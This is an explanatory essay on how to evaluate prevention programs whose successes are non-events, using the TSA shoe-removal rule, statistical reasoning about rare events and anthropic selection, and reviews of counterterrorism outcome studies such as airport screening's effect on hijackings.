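# Evaluating prevention programs whose successes are non-events

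## Why prevention is hard to evaluate when nothing happens

Prevention programs try to keep a harm from happening, or to make it rarer or milder. Examples include vaccination campaigns, fire codes, flood levees, airport screening and nuclear deterrence. Program evaluation, the study of whether public programs work, usually starts from visible results, such as pupils who learned to read or patients who recovered. A prevention program succeeds when a harm does not occur, but the harm would also not occur if there had never been any danger. Evaluators therefore need other ways to tell whether the program worked or there was nothing to prevent.

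### The shoe rule

On December 22, 2001, a passenger named Richard Reid tried to ignite explosives in his sneakers aboard American Airlines Flight 63 from Paris to Miami, as Fox 32 Chicago's *Inside the shoe bomb plot that changed airport security* recounts. US airports began having passengers take off their shoes for screening. According to Travel Weekly's *It's official*, the practice became formal policy in 2006. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) dropped it in July 2025. No shoe bomb went off on an American airliner during those nineteen years.

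Perhaps the rule worked, and would-be bombers gave up on shoes because they knew screeners would look inside them. In September 2026, the TSA's administrator, David Cummins, claimed similar credit for the agency's whole system, telling CBS News, "We have kept the skies safe" (*Is the TSA making airport security more convenient*).

Shoe bombings may also be absent because hardly anyone was going to attempt one. View from the Wing's *Did Shoe Bomber Richard Reid Win In The End?*, a post on a travel blog, gives two facts that support this explanation. Nobody has used shoe bombs against American targets that do not check shoes. And a TSA security assessment, accidentally filed in court by the agency in 2013, stated that as of mid-2011 it knew of no terrorist group in the country actively plotting against civil aviation. Neither fact settles the matter. A charge small enough to fit in a shoe can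 threaten an aircraft in flight but does far less damage in a shopping mall, so a bomber who had given up on airports had little reason to use the same device elsewhere. Terrorist groups may also have left aviation alone because of the screening. The blogger concedes that the prospect of more Richard Reids without the shoe-screening rule is "a very difficult counterfactual to disprove".

Travel Weekly notes that many other countries had already let passengers keep their shoes on as their scanners improved. But if no shoe bombings occur with or without the shoe-removal rule, comparing countries is little help in judging whether the rule prevents them.

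The end of the rule has produced the same problem with the sides reversed. The Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent, justified the change by citing hospitality and shorter waits (press release reprinted in ABQ Sunport, *No More Bare Feet*, 2025). Its secretary at the time, Kristi Noem, said that newer technology and several layers of screening made the change possible (Michigan Public, *Shoes off at the airport?*, 2025). The department's inspector general sent undercover testers through checkpoints with simulated weapons and explosives, and the investigators afterwards questioned whether the scanners could detect threats in footwear (CBS News, *A security warning, buried*). Senator Tammy Duckworth cited the audit in a letter demanding the old rule back (WTOP News, *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its 'shoes-on' policy*, 2026). Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, told a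 House hearing in November 2026 that the agency had never put travelers at risk (Price, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing 'very concerning'*, 2026).

The undercover tests address only part of this dispute. The expected number of shoe bombings per year is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Sending testers through checkpoints with fake bombs helps measure the chance of success, but not how many people would try. The absence of shoe bombings doesn't vindicate either policy, whether over nineteen years under the old one or in the months since July 2025 under the new one.

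### Terms

A *non-event* is the absence of the harm that a program exists to prevent. A household wraps its water pipes in October, and by March no pipe has burst. The wrapping may have prevented a burst, or the winter may have been too mild to cause one.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the program, a definition close to the one in the World Bank's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions*. If someone takes a pill for a headache and the headache is gone an hour later, the counterfactual is how that person would have felt after the same hour without the pill. Nobody can observe this, so evaluators use a substitute, ideally a group of similar people who took no pill. Where no such group exists, they use a forecast. UK government guidance on the quality of impact evaluations lists comparing actual with predicted results among the weaker designs, because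 the counterfactual is predicted rather than measured. For rare harms, a forecast is often the only option, and one that overstates the harm expected without the program can make even an ineffective program look good.

The *base rate* is how often the harm would occur each year without the program. Suppose that thieves take one in twenty unlocked bicycles from a station rack each year. If a commuter buys a lock and still has the bicycle a year later, the lock probably made no difference, since nineteen times out of twenty the bicycle would have been there anyway. If thieves took nine in ten unlocked bicycles, the lock would probably be the reason the commuter still had it. When a program has run for decades, recent records cover only years with the program, so evaluators have to estimate the base rate from other evidence.

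An *output measure* counts what a program does, while an *outcome measure* tracks the harm, or risk of harm, that the program should reduce. How often a child brushes her teeth is an output, and how many new cavities the dentist finds is an outcome. For the shoe rule, the number of shoes X-rayed is an output, while attacks, or the chance that a bomb gets past the checkpoint, are outcomes. Even a good outcome measure doesn't show what would have happened without the program, since a year without cavities may be due more to diet than to brushing. Finding out takes a separate study, and agencies have been slow to commission such studies. *Performance Measurement and Evaluation*, a 2011 glossary from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reports that most federal agencies tracked performance measures but few seemed to evaluate their programs regularly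 and in depth.

### Two opposite errors

Faced with a non-event, an evaluator can credit a useless program or scrap a useful one.

When people wrongly credit a useless program with preventing harm, they keep spending money and time on it. If the shoe rule prevented no attacks, millions of passengers took off their shoes for no benefit, and screeners could have spent that time on something else. People who trust a useless program may also neglect precautions that work. The mistake tends to last because each year without an incident looks like more evidence that the program works.

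Ending a useful program lets the harm it prevented return, and the damage depends on how severe the harm is and how soon anyone notices. A city that stops disinfecting its water will probably discover its mistake within weeks. Officials who end protection against an event that happens once in fifty years may well retire before it happens, and until then its absence will seem to justify their decision.

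*Between individualism and social solidarity in vaccination policy*, an article about Israel's 2013 campaign with the oral polio vaccine, describes a "paradox of success" in which successful campaigns make a disease less threatening and people then see less need for the campaigns. A physician interviewed for the article said that after years of prevention "it is very hard to convince people to get vaccinated", and that a single case of polio would have made the job much easier. This is one insider's view, and it does not measure how many parents stayed away for that reason.

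When evaluators cannot tell from the record whether a program is useful, its survival tends to depend on who bears the burden of proof, not on evidence about the program. If an agency must prove that its programs against rare harms reduce those harms before it gets another year's funding, it will lose nearly all of them, including the good ones. If critics must prove that a program is useless before anyone closes it, hardly any will close.

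### Hazards by the feedback they give

How hard it is to avoid these errors depends largely on how often the harm occurs.

Suppose that inspectors visit 10,000 homes and 10 of them catch fire in the following year, while 40 catch fire among 10,000 similar homes that weren't visited. The visits prevented about 30 fires, a reduction of 75 percent ((40 − 10)/40). This estimate depends on the two groups of homes being similar. According to the UK government guidance, a measured difference may come from the groups themselves rather than the policy if the comparison group is badly matched. For example, homeowners who ask for a visit may already be more careful. When a harm is as frequent as house fires, an evaluator can deal with this problem by assigning visits at random, and can have an answer within a few years.

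Hurricanes and terrorist attacks are infrequent. A town may go decades without a major hurricane, so its yearly record includes too few storms to show a modest improvement. When one does hit, it tests the preparations, and engineers can compare the damage with an estimate of what an unprotected town would have suffered. Terrorism prevention is harder to evaluate in one respect, because attackers, unlike hurricanes, respond to security. They may switch to another target or method when their usual one is protected, which evaluators call *displacement*. Fewer attacks on airports are no gain if the same people attack trains instead. But outsiders can check claims of foiled plots against arrests and court files, evidence that storms don't leave, and mock attackers can probe a defense at any time.

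The Y2K problem, the fear that computers would fail when 1999 gave way to 2000, had one main date, and nobody can rerun that night with less preparation. But thousands of organizations faced the date change at the same time, and they had prepared to very different degrees, so the evidence comes from comparing them. People still disagree about what the comparison proves.

Some of the harms that programs try to prevent have never happened. No two great powers have fought a nuclear war, and no AI system has caused a catastrophe of the kind that funders of AI risk reduction have in mind, such as mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control. An evaluator therefore has no cases of the harm to compare, with or without the program. The remaining evidence is indirect: near misses, tests of single components, smaller failures of a related kind, models, and competing explanations of why the harm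 hasn't happened. Near misses help only if they share their causes with the full disaster, which is hard to check when there has never been one. The record may also suffer from a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when the cases we can observe are not a fair sample of all cases, since nobody would be left to record a war that killed everyone.

### Two paradoxes with similar names

The *preparedness paradox* is that successful preparation makes a threat look exaggerated afterwards. *Perception of the threat of War in Israel* describes a possible instance. Israelis increasingly stopped seeing rockets as a personal risk, and the article suggests that the Iron Dome missile defense system may have reassured them. It reports that some civilians were killed or injured in the Gaza conflicts of 2009, 2012 and 2014 because they disregarded the civil defense authority's instructions. The link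 to Iron Dome is conjecture. The system entered service only in 2011, so it cannot explain the 2009 casualties, and the article also points to people's tendency to get used to a lasting threat.

The term "preparedness paradox" applies only when preparation limited the damage, which is usually the point in dispute. An official who uses the term to answer critics is therefore assuming that the program worked.

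The *prevention paradox*, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in 1981, is a different idea. As *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* restates it, a measure that brings large benefits to a population may offer little to each person who takes part. This is because few people have a high risk of a given disease and many have a low or medium risk, so the larger group produces more of the cases, as *Synergising Public Health Concepts with the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction* explains for disaster planners.

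Suppose 1,000 people have a 10 percent risk of a heart attack over ten years, and 99,000 have a 1 percent risk. The high-risk group will have about 100 heart attacks and everyone else about 990. A change of diet that halves everyone's risk would prevent 545 heart attacks, compared with 50 if only the high-risk group made the change. Yet an ordinary participant's risk falls only from 1 percent to half a percent. For every 200 of these people who change their diet, one avoids a heart attack and the other 199 have the same outcome they would have had anyway.

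Even if everyone knew about the 545 heart attacks, Rose's paradox would remain, because people could still find the personal gain too small to bother with. The preparedness paradox would disappear if people could see what would have happened without the program. The two are easy to confuse because both can weaken public support for a program that works. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people used Rose's term for the complaint that precautions had been needless because the predicted wave never came. Evaluators should keep the two apart because, where Rose's paradox applies, the benefit may be perfectly measurable in the population, and it is a mistake to look for it in participants' testimony.

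### The cases and the order of work

Since the attacks of September 11, 2001, governments have added screening, watch lists and many other counterterrorism programs. An evaluator needs to know whether anyone has measured their effect on attacks.

Evaluating surveillance is a narrower version of the problem. The US National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and officials defended its surveillance by citing the number of plots they said it had helped to foil.

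Governments and companies spent heavily on Y2K remediation, the repair of software that stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Little broke on January 1, 2000, and people still argue over why.

Nuclear deterrence is the threat to answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Its defenders credit it with preventing a third world war, but the evidence is a single long period without one, which several other explanations also fit.

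Disaster preparedness includes levees, raised houses and stronger roofs. Storms and floods eventually come, so engineers can estimate the losses these measures avoided.

U.S. homeland security spending rose sharply after 2001. Because nobody can count attacks that did not occur, some analysts calculate how many attacks the spending would have to prevent to pay for itself.

The evaluator's steps run in the following order, here with the shoe rule as the example.

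1. State the counterfactual. For the shoe rule it is a passenger who walks through the scanner in shoes, with bomb-sniffing dogs and reinforced cockpit doors still in place. An airport with no security at all is the wrong comparison.
2. Calculate what the record can show. How surprising would nineteen quiet years be if, without the rule, someone would have tried a shoe bomb every five years, or every fifty?
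3. Look for outcome studies, meaning research that has already measured the effect on attacks or on the risk of them.
4. Check claimed successes one at a time, and ask of each whether the plot was real and whether the program was what stopped it.
5. Use comparisons between places, periods or organizations with different amounts of protection.
6. Choose measures that will be more informative in future than a count of shoes or a count of attacks.
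7. Decide under what remains unknown, which in this case means weighing passengers' time against a reduction in risk that nobody can observe directly.

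## How much a record without disasters can show

Once the evaluator has stated the counterfactual, they can ask how likely a record without disasters was with the program and how likely it was without it. The record is evidence for the program only to the extent that it was more likely with the program than without it. For rare harms, the two probabilities are often close, even after decades.

### Fifty quiet years

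The standard way to calculate the chance of a record without disasters is the Poisson model, which assumes that disasters strike independently at a constant average rate of r per year. The chance of no disaster in T years is then exp(−rT), where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. For example, if each year carries a 2 percent risk, multiplying the yearly chances of no disaster gives 0.98^50, or about a 36 percent chance of no disaster in fifty years. The formula gives exp(−0.02 × 50), or about 37 percent.

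Suppose a certain kind of disaster is known to strike a city once every 50 years on average. The city starts a program that is said to halve the rate, and 50 years pass without a disaster. The chance of that record is exp(−1), or 37 percent, if the program is useless and exp(−0.5), or 61 percent, if it halves the rate. The record is therefore about 1.65 times as likely if the program works. An evaluator who initially gave the program a 50 percent chance of working should now give it about 62 percent (1.65 ÷ 2.65), which is a small increase after 50 years.

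Even if a program stopped every disaster, a quiet record would raise the evaluator's belief in it only to 73 percent, because a useless program has a 37 percent chance of the same record. A single disaster in the fifty years would lower belief that the program halves the risk to about 45 percent, so a council that scrapped the program on those grounds would be acting on very weak evidence.

### How long the wait would have to be

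Many evaluators instead use a significance test, rejecting the hypothesis of "no effect" if a useless program would have had less than a 5 percent chance of such a good record. In the city's case, a record without disasters passes this test on its own only after 150 years, when exp(−0.02 × 150) falls to 5 percent.

Even a program that halves the rate of disasters, as its supporters claim, would probably fail this test. Its chance of going 150 years without a disaster is exp(−1.5), or 22 percent. This is the test's *power*, the chance that it detects an effect that exists. In the other 78 percent of cases, at least one disaster would occur and the test would miss the effect.

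A better test allows some disasters and counts them. Over 1,000 years the city should expect 20 disasters without the program and 10 if the program halves the rate. If the evaluator declares success at 12 or fewer, a useless program would pass about 4 percent of the time and one that halves the rate about 79 percent of the time, close to the 80 percent power researchers usually aim for. So the evaluator needs a period with roughly 20 expected disasters, which is 1,000 years at one every 50 years. This assumes the city knows its base rate exactly. If it had to estimate the rate from the years before the program, it would need nearly 2,000 years of records from before and about as many from after. The same shortage of events weakens statistical tests of whether war has declined.

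Because the test depends on how many disasters were expected rather than how many years passed, twenty similar cities could supply the same evidence in fifty years. This helps researchers on driverless cars, who know the base rate for human drivers and can gather miles from many vehicles at once, but they still need a very large number of miles. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatality per 100 million miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) calculated that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that they are at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

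Showing that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers takes more miles than showing that they are as safe. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20 percent improvement and Volvo's figure of 5 billion for a 50 percent improvement. The two must rest on different tests or assumptions, since the smaller improvement is much harder to detect. According to the paper, both also used the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The exact mileage doesn't affect the broader conclusion of *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

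### The rule of three

RAND's figure of 275 million miles matches the rule of three. After n trials without an event, 3/n is an approximate upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, on the event's probability in each trial. The rule works because an event with probability p in each trial has a chance of about exp(−pn) of never occurring in n trials, and that chance falls to 5 percent when pn is 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to doctors reading reports of operations without complications, for samples of more than 30.

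The limit is often surprisingly high. For the city's fifty years without a disaster, it is 3/50, or 6 percent a year, three times the base rate. At this level of confidence, the record can't rule out that the program has made disasters more than twice as frequent.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give a medical example. A dye that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent for the new dye's risk, twelve times the known risk of the old dye. The limit would fall to the old dye's risk after about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

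The upper limit of 1.8 percent is implausibly high as an estimate of the new dye's risk. Winkler and his coauthors add what a doctor might believe beforehand, that the new dye is probably about as risky as the old one and very unlikely to be more than five times as risky. With that starting belief, the 167 clean cases give an estimate of 0.022 percent, about one-eightieth of the upper limit. Nearly all the difference comes from the starting belief, because so few patients had taken the new dye.

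The value of a zero count also depends on how thoroughly people searched for the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. An agency that reports no intrusions into its computers has shown little if it had no way to detect them.

### Limits are not estimates

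People easily mistake an upper limit for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how this can happen in drug regulation. When companies learn of a side effect only after a drug is on sale, regulatory guidance tells them to use the rule of three to assign it a frequency. If the trials included 300 patients and none had the side effect, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 100, which becomes the assigned frequency even if the true figure is 1 in 100,000.

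The physicist Adrian Kent examined the same confusion in a case with much higher stakes. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would set off a reaction consuming the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and that stars were not turning into strange matter at any noticeable rate. Three of them used this evidence to calculate that the chance of catastrophe during the collider's planned ten years was at most 2 in 100 million.

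They added that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that this does not follow. Five hundred million years is 50 million ten-year runs. If the risk per run were at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes over that time would be one, and the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63 percent.

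The limit is equally compatible with no risk at all, which is what accepted theory implied. As Kent says, not seeing an effect that a larger risk would produce doesn't tell us the actual risk. He proposes judging a limit by asking whether we would go ahead if the true risk were that high. With a world population of 6 billion, a risk of 2 in 100 million means 120 expected deaths, and Kent thinks the collider would clearly never have been approved if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The limits also depended heavily on physical assumptions. A second group of physicists, reasoning from the Moon's survival, obtained figures from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in 50 billion.

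Kent's rule errs on the side of assuming more danger, so it suits someone deciding whether to permit something dangerous. But it can mislead someone evaluating a prevention program, because using the highest plausible base rate makes the program seem to have prevented more harm than it probably did.

Winkler and colleagues describe a case in which a "conservative", or cautiously high, estimate of the false-positive rate made the danger to a child look smaller. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three put the false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. At that upper limit, the chance that she had the disorder was below 2 percent, compared with about 5 percent at their best estimate of 1 in 14,000.

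### When nobody knows the base rate

Unlike the city in the example, most evaluators of programs against rare harms don't know how often the harm would occur without the program. If shoe bombs would otherwise have gone off on American airliners once every five years on average, the chance of nineteen years without one was only about 2 percent, and the record is good evidence that something prevented them. If they would have gone off once every fifty years, the chance was 68 percent, and the record is hardly evidence of prevention.

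Waiting longer does not reveal whether a program prevented disasters or they were rare anyway. Suppose a disaster would strike once in 1,000 years without the program, and the program is useless. Compare this with a disaster that would strike once in 50 years without a program that prevents 95 percent of cases. Since 5 percent of 1 in 50 is 1 in 1,000, disasters occur at the same rate in both situations, and a quiet record of any length is equally likely. Even a disaster would not help distinguish the two explanations, because it is also equally likely under both.

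The table shows what fifty quiet years do to the beliefs of an evaluator who starts by giving equal weight to four possibilities.

| Base rate without the program | Effect of the program | Chance of fifty quiet years | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 years | None | 37% | 25% | 11% |
| 1 in 50 years | Prevents 95% | 95% | 25% | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 years | None | 95% | 25% | 29% |
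| 1 in 1,000 years | Prevents 95% | 99.8% | 25% | 31% |

After the quiet years, the probability that the program works rises from 50 to 60 percent, and the probability that the danger was ever as high as 1 in 50 falls from 50 to 40 percent. The two explanations in the middle rows remain tied at 29 percent, but they differ greatly in what would happen if the city ended the program. The chance of a disaster in the next fifty years would be 63 percent under the explanation with the 1 in 50 danger and 5 percent under the other.

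The difficulty remains even if an evaluator starts from a neutral belief about the rate. Statisticians have several standard candidates for such a belief, and the choice among them matters a lot when there are no events, though it rarely matters with plenty of data. In Winkler and colleagues' calculations for ten trials without an event, the upper limit on the rate ranged from almost zero to 24 percent, depending on which supposedly neutral belief they used.

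### What can break the tie

The most direct remedy is outside evidence about the base rate. If the city's archives listed ten disasters in the 500 years before the program, they would rule out a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Old records are useful only if the danger has stayed much the same. They can't show the present fire risk in a city that has since replaced its wooden houses with brick. Sometimes researchers can study the causes instead. Astronomers, for example, now estimate the risk of asteroid impacts more by searching for nearby asteroids than by counting old craters.

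Comparison with places that have no program also helps. Suppose that twenty similar cities have none. Over fifty years they should have about one disaster between them if the base rate is 1 in 1,000, and about twenty if it is 1 in 50, so evaluators could soon tell the two explanations apart. The cities have to face the same danger, but governments tend to put programs where they expect the most trouble. If a program against terrorism shifted attacks to the unprotected cities, that would also make it look better than it is.

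A third source is smaller events of the same kind, which are usually more frequent. (Where the harm itself is frequent, as airline hijackings once were, researchers can count it directly.) For many hazards, frequency falls fairly regularly with size, so a researcher can fit a curve to the small events and extend it to the large ones. The result depends heavily on the slope of the curve. If frequency is proportional to size raised to the power −a, events a thousand times larger are a thousand times rarer when a is 1, about 250 times rarer when a is 0.8, and about 4,000 times rarer when a is 1.2. A few decades of data may not be enough to distinguish between these slopes.

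Extending the curve also assumes that large events come from the same process as small ones. A fire that leaps from roof to roof across a district may spread in a way that kitchen fires never do. Even if the base rate scales, the program's effect may not. Smoke alarms that keep half of small fires from spreading might do nothing in a firestorm. For asteroid impacts, *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) notes that a distribution of crater sizes shows only averages over time, which can mislead if the number of incoming objects varies. The Moon preserves its craters better than the Earth does, but most of its large ones date from an unusually heavy bombardment about four billion years ago.

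### The anthropic shadow

That paper is mainly about the selection effect that arises because nobody would be left to record an extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom call the range of disasters we could not have observed the "anthropic shadow" and argue that it makes estimates of risk from the historical record too low.

The paper's simplest example is a huge volcanic eruption. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also be alive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets where people could look back on the period, 50 would have had an eruption, or 1 in 11. The true chance, 1 in 2, is 5.5 times as high. This factor is larger for deadlier events, and the paper concludes that historical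 estimates deserve no confidence for an event that nobody could survive.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in a working paper, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts the arithmetic but argues that it leaves out some of the evidence, because people who have survived a long time should take their survival as a sign that deadly events are rare. On his analysis, this cancels the distortion.

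A calculation with the same numbers shows how. Suppose people look back over eleven periods, find one eruption, and compare two hypotheses: that the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 2, or that it is 1 in 11. Among survivors, exactly one eruption in eleven periods is about four times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2, which is the effect the shadow argument relies on. But people are about 280 times as likely to survive all eleven periods if the chance is 1 in 11 (39 percent) as they are if it is 1 in 2 (0.14 percent). Together, these two effects favor the lower rate by about 72 to 1. One head in eleven coin tosses would favor a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a fair coin by exactly the same ratio, even though survival has no effect on which tosses are observed.

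The dispute is about whether people may count their own survival as evidence, given that they could not have observed anything else. One argument against doing so is that someone who fishes with a wide-meshed net and catches only big fish learns nothing about the small ones. Thomas replies that the mesh itself can be evidence. If someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its wide mesh is good evidence that the pond has no small fish. He also imagines a Martian, at no risk from volcanoes on Earth, who studies the Earth's geological record. She could have found that humanity had died out, so she can treat its survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. A human with the same record knows everything relevant that she knows, and Thomas sees no reason for the two to reach different conclusions.

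He concedes that part of this is open to challenge. Philosophers disagree about how people should reason from facts about who they are, and under some of the competing theories the estimate would depend on how many people ever live. In a preprint, *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, Burock (2025) objects more broadly that the underlying problem arises for anything subject to uncertain selection, whether or not it involves observers, and that anthropic reasoning bypasses the established methods for dealing with it.

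The choice between these views can change an estimate a great deal. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used the formula from the city example in a 2019 study of natural extinction risk, which Thomas discusses. If humans had a 7 in 100,000 chance of natural extinction each year, the probability of lasting 200,000 years would be exp(−14), about one in a million. Survival therefore counts heavily against a rate that high. But the researchers worried that a species may need a long quiet period before it can study its own past, so any species that did so would find one. In the extreme version of their model, where humans only recently became able to do this, the 200,000 years are no evidence about the rate at all. Thomas replies that humans would have been unlikely to reach this stage if the rate was high.

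The disagreement matters less for some risks. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for a limit on the rate of events that would destroy whole regions of space, without relying on our survival as evidence. They reasoned that if such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. They concluded with 95 percent confidence that such events happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas simply counts the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang as quiet years and, by the rule of three, gets a limit of once every 4.5 billion years. The two limits differ by less than a factor of two.

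The anthropic shadow doesn't affect programs against shoe bombs or hurricanes, because those disasters leave plenty of people to keep records. For a program against extinction, the base rate without protection would still be unknown even if Thomas is right. Survival would be evidence that extinction-level events have been rare given whatever protection people had at the time. For asteroids, that rate is close to the base rate, because people had no protection against them for nearly all of human history. When people created a danger and began guarding against it at almost the same time, there is no long unprotected record.

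## Looking for outcome studies: the evidence on counterterrorism programs

The evaluator's next step is to look for existing outcome studies. For *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) searched for outcome studies of every kind of counterterrorism program and found seven that met a moderate standard of quality.

Their work is a systematic review, in which researchers set their search terms and standards beforehand so that they can't pick only the studies that suit them. The Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes reviews of research on social programs, approved their plan.

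### From 20,000 publications to seven

The review covered any program meant to prevent, detect, manage or respond to terrorism, from foreign aid to hospital procedures. It also included many outcomes besides attacks, such as public fear and the ability to find anthrax spores in the mail. Even so, little of the literature was relevant. In peer-reviewed journals, 96 percent of the articles were what Lum and colleagues call thought pieces, and only 3 percent analyzed data.

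| Stage of the search | Publications left |
|---|---|
| Articles, books and reports on terrorism | Over 20,000 |
| Title or abstract hinted at an evaluation | 354 |
| Seemed on a closer look to involve an evaluation, and the reviewers could get a copy | 80 |
| Tested a link between a program and an outcome, however weakly | 21 |
| Used a moderately rigorous method | 10 |
| Not medical | 7 |

Of the 80 publications, 59 were excluded, leaving 21. Some of the excluded publications described how a program operated, some claimed success without testing it, and some reported whether people said they felt prepared for another attack.

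Lum and colleagues used the middle of a five-point scale as a guide to what counted as "moderately rigorous". On that scale, a randomized experiment scores 5 and a simple correlation scores 1 or 2. A study could qualify if it compared places or groups with and without the program, controlled statistically for other influences, or tracked events over time before and after the program began. If they had required randomized experiments, they would have had no studies to report.

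In the last cut, Lum and colleagues removed a simulation of smallpox vaccination, a test of a nerve-gas treatment on monkeys, and a study of a blood test for anthrax. They reasoned that most medical research on these subjects never mentions terrorism, so three studies could not represent it. The figure of seven therefore leaves out much of what is known about treating attack victims. It may also miss some evaluations of prevention, because the reviewers searched in English, had no access to classified work, and could not obtain 26 of the 64 books on their list.

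### What the seven studies found

The seven studies contain 86 findings because most examined several policies and several kinds of attack. Lum and colleagues averaged the findings for each type of policy where they had enough. A negative number means fewer events after the policy.

| Policy | Events counted | Average change per period | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal detectors and passenger screening | Hijackings | −6.3 | −8.8 to −3.1 |
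| Metal detectors and passenger screening | Other terrorist attacks | +6.8 | +3.7 to +9.8 |
| Fortified embassies, protection for diplomats | Attacks of several kinds | −0.5 | −2.2 to +1.3 |
| Military retaliation | Attacks soon afterwards | +15.3 | +3.5 to +27.2 |
| Political change (a harder-line party in power in Spain, the end of the Cold War) | Attacks of several kinds | +6.2 | −0.5 to +12.8 |

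The retaliation studies covered Israeli strikes and the American bombing of Libya in 1986. The increase in terrorism after the raid on Libya consisted mostly of threats, minor bombings and other incidents without casualties, and the researchers found no long-run effect in either direction. United Nations resolutions against terrorism had no measurable effect, except for one on hijacking that also supported metal detectors.

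Lum and colleagues also list harsher punishment for hijackers as a policy with no discernible effect. The only study of it was by the economist William Landes, but he reported that longer sentences went with fewer hijackings. Lum and colleagues took their figures from a version of his model that also accounts for hijackings abroad. When a review has only one study of a policy, its finding can depend on which of the study's models the reviewers choose.

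Across all the findings with a known margin of error, the average change was +0.3 events, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lum and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration. The findings cover periods from a month to a year and events from threats to killings.

The averages also look more precise than they are. Four of the seven studies have the economists Walter Enders, Todd Sandler or Jon Cauley among their authors, and five draw on versions of the same chronology of terrorist incidents. All five studies of airport security examine the same event, the tightening of security in the early 1970s, so they are not five independent tests of whether screening works.

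### Metal detectors and hijackings

Airline hijacking is the best-documented case in counterterrorism. *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (Landes, 1978) counts eight hijackings and attempted hijackings of American airliners from 1961 to 1967, and 124 from 1968 to 1972. Starting on January 5, 1973, airlines had to search all passengers and carry-on bags for weapons. One hijacking followed that year, and there were ten in the next three years.

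The usual way to analyze such a change is an *interrupted time series*, which compares the pattern of events before and after a known date. Six of the seven studies in the review used a version of it. In its simplest form the model is

y(t) = a + b × y(t − 1) + c × P(t) + e(t)

Here y(t) is the number of attacks in quarter t, and b is the share of one quarter's level that carries over into the next. P(t) is 0 before the policy and 1 afterwards, and e(t) is chance variation. The policy's immediate effect is c, and its eventual effect is c/(1 − b). If a is 3, b is 0.5 and c is −2, attacks average 6 a quarter before the policy, drop to 4 in its first quarter and 3 in its second, and settle at 2. The counterfactual is that attacks would have continued to average 6 a quarter.

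Landes used a related method. He estimated how the quarterly number of hijackings had varied with the chance of capture, the chance of prison and the length of sentences, while allowing for such things as the number of flights and unemployment. Using only data up to the end of 1972, he then predicted what would have happened without mandatory screening if the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level. The model gave 52 to 71 hijackings between 1973 and the third quarter of 1976. Since 11 occurred, the new measures prevented 41 to 60. (His summary puts the upper figure at 67, but his cost calculations match 60.)

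A forecast like this is wrong if hijacking was about to decline anyway, and there are signs that it was. In 1969, 96 percent of hijackers wanted to go to Cuba. By 1972 only 25 percent did, after people heard how Cuba treated hijackers. A second wave began in late 1971, when a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in ransom. Seventeen people tried to copy him and none succeeded, so that method had also lost much of its appeal before the searches began.

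Landes tested the idea that hijacking was a passing fad by looking abroad. If American hijackings fell only because the fad ended, the American chance of capture should explain foreign hijackings about as well as it explained American ones. It did not explain them at all. His figures also allow a rougher check. Hijackings outside the United States fell from 174 in 1968–1972 to 56 afterwards. If American hijackings had fallen in the same proportion, there would have been about 40 after 1972. There were 11, which suggests that American measures prevented about 29. That is fewer than Landes's forecast implies, but still a large effect. The estimate may be too low, because any foreign airports that began screening at the same time would also have had fewer hijackings as a result.

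Metal detectors may not explain the whole drop in hijackings. On February 15, 1973, six weeks after the searches became mandatory, the United States and Cuba signed a treaty requiring each to extradite or punish hijackers. Landes attributed about 55 percent of the prevented hijackings to deterrence at the checkpoint and the rest to the higher chance of capture once a hijacking had begun. Screening probably helped raise the chance of capture too, since crews could more safely assume that a hijacker who claimed to have a weapon was bluffing.

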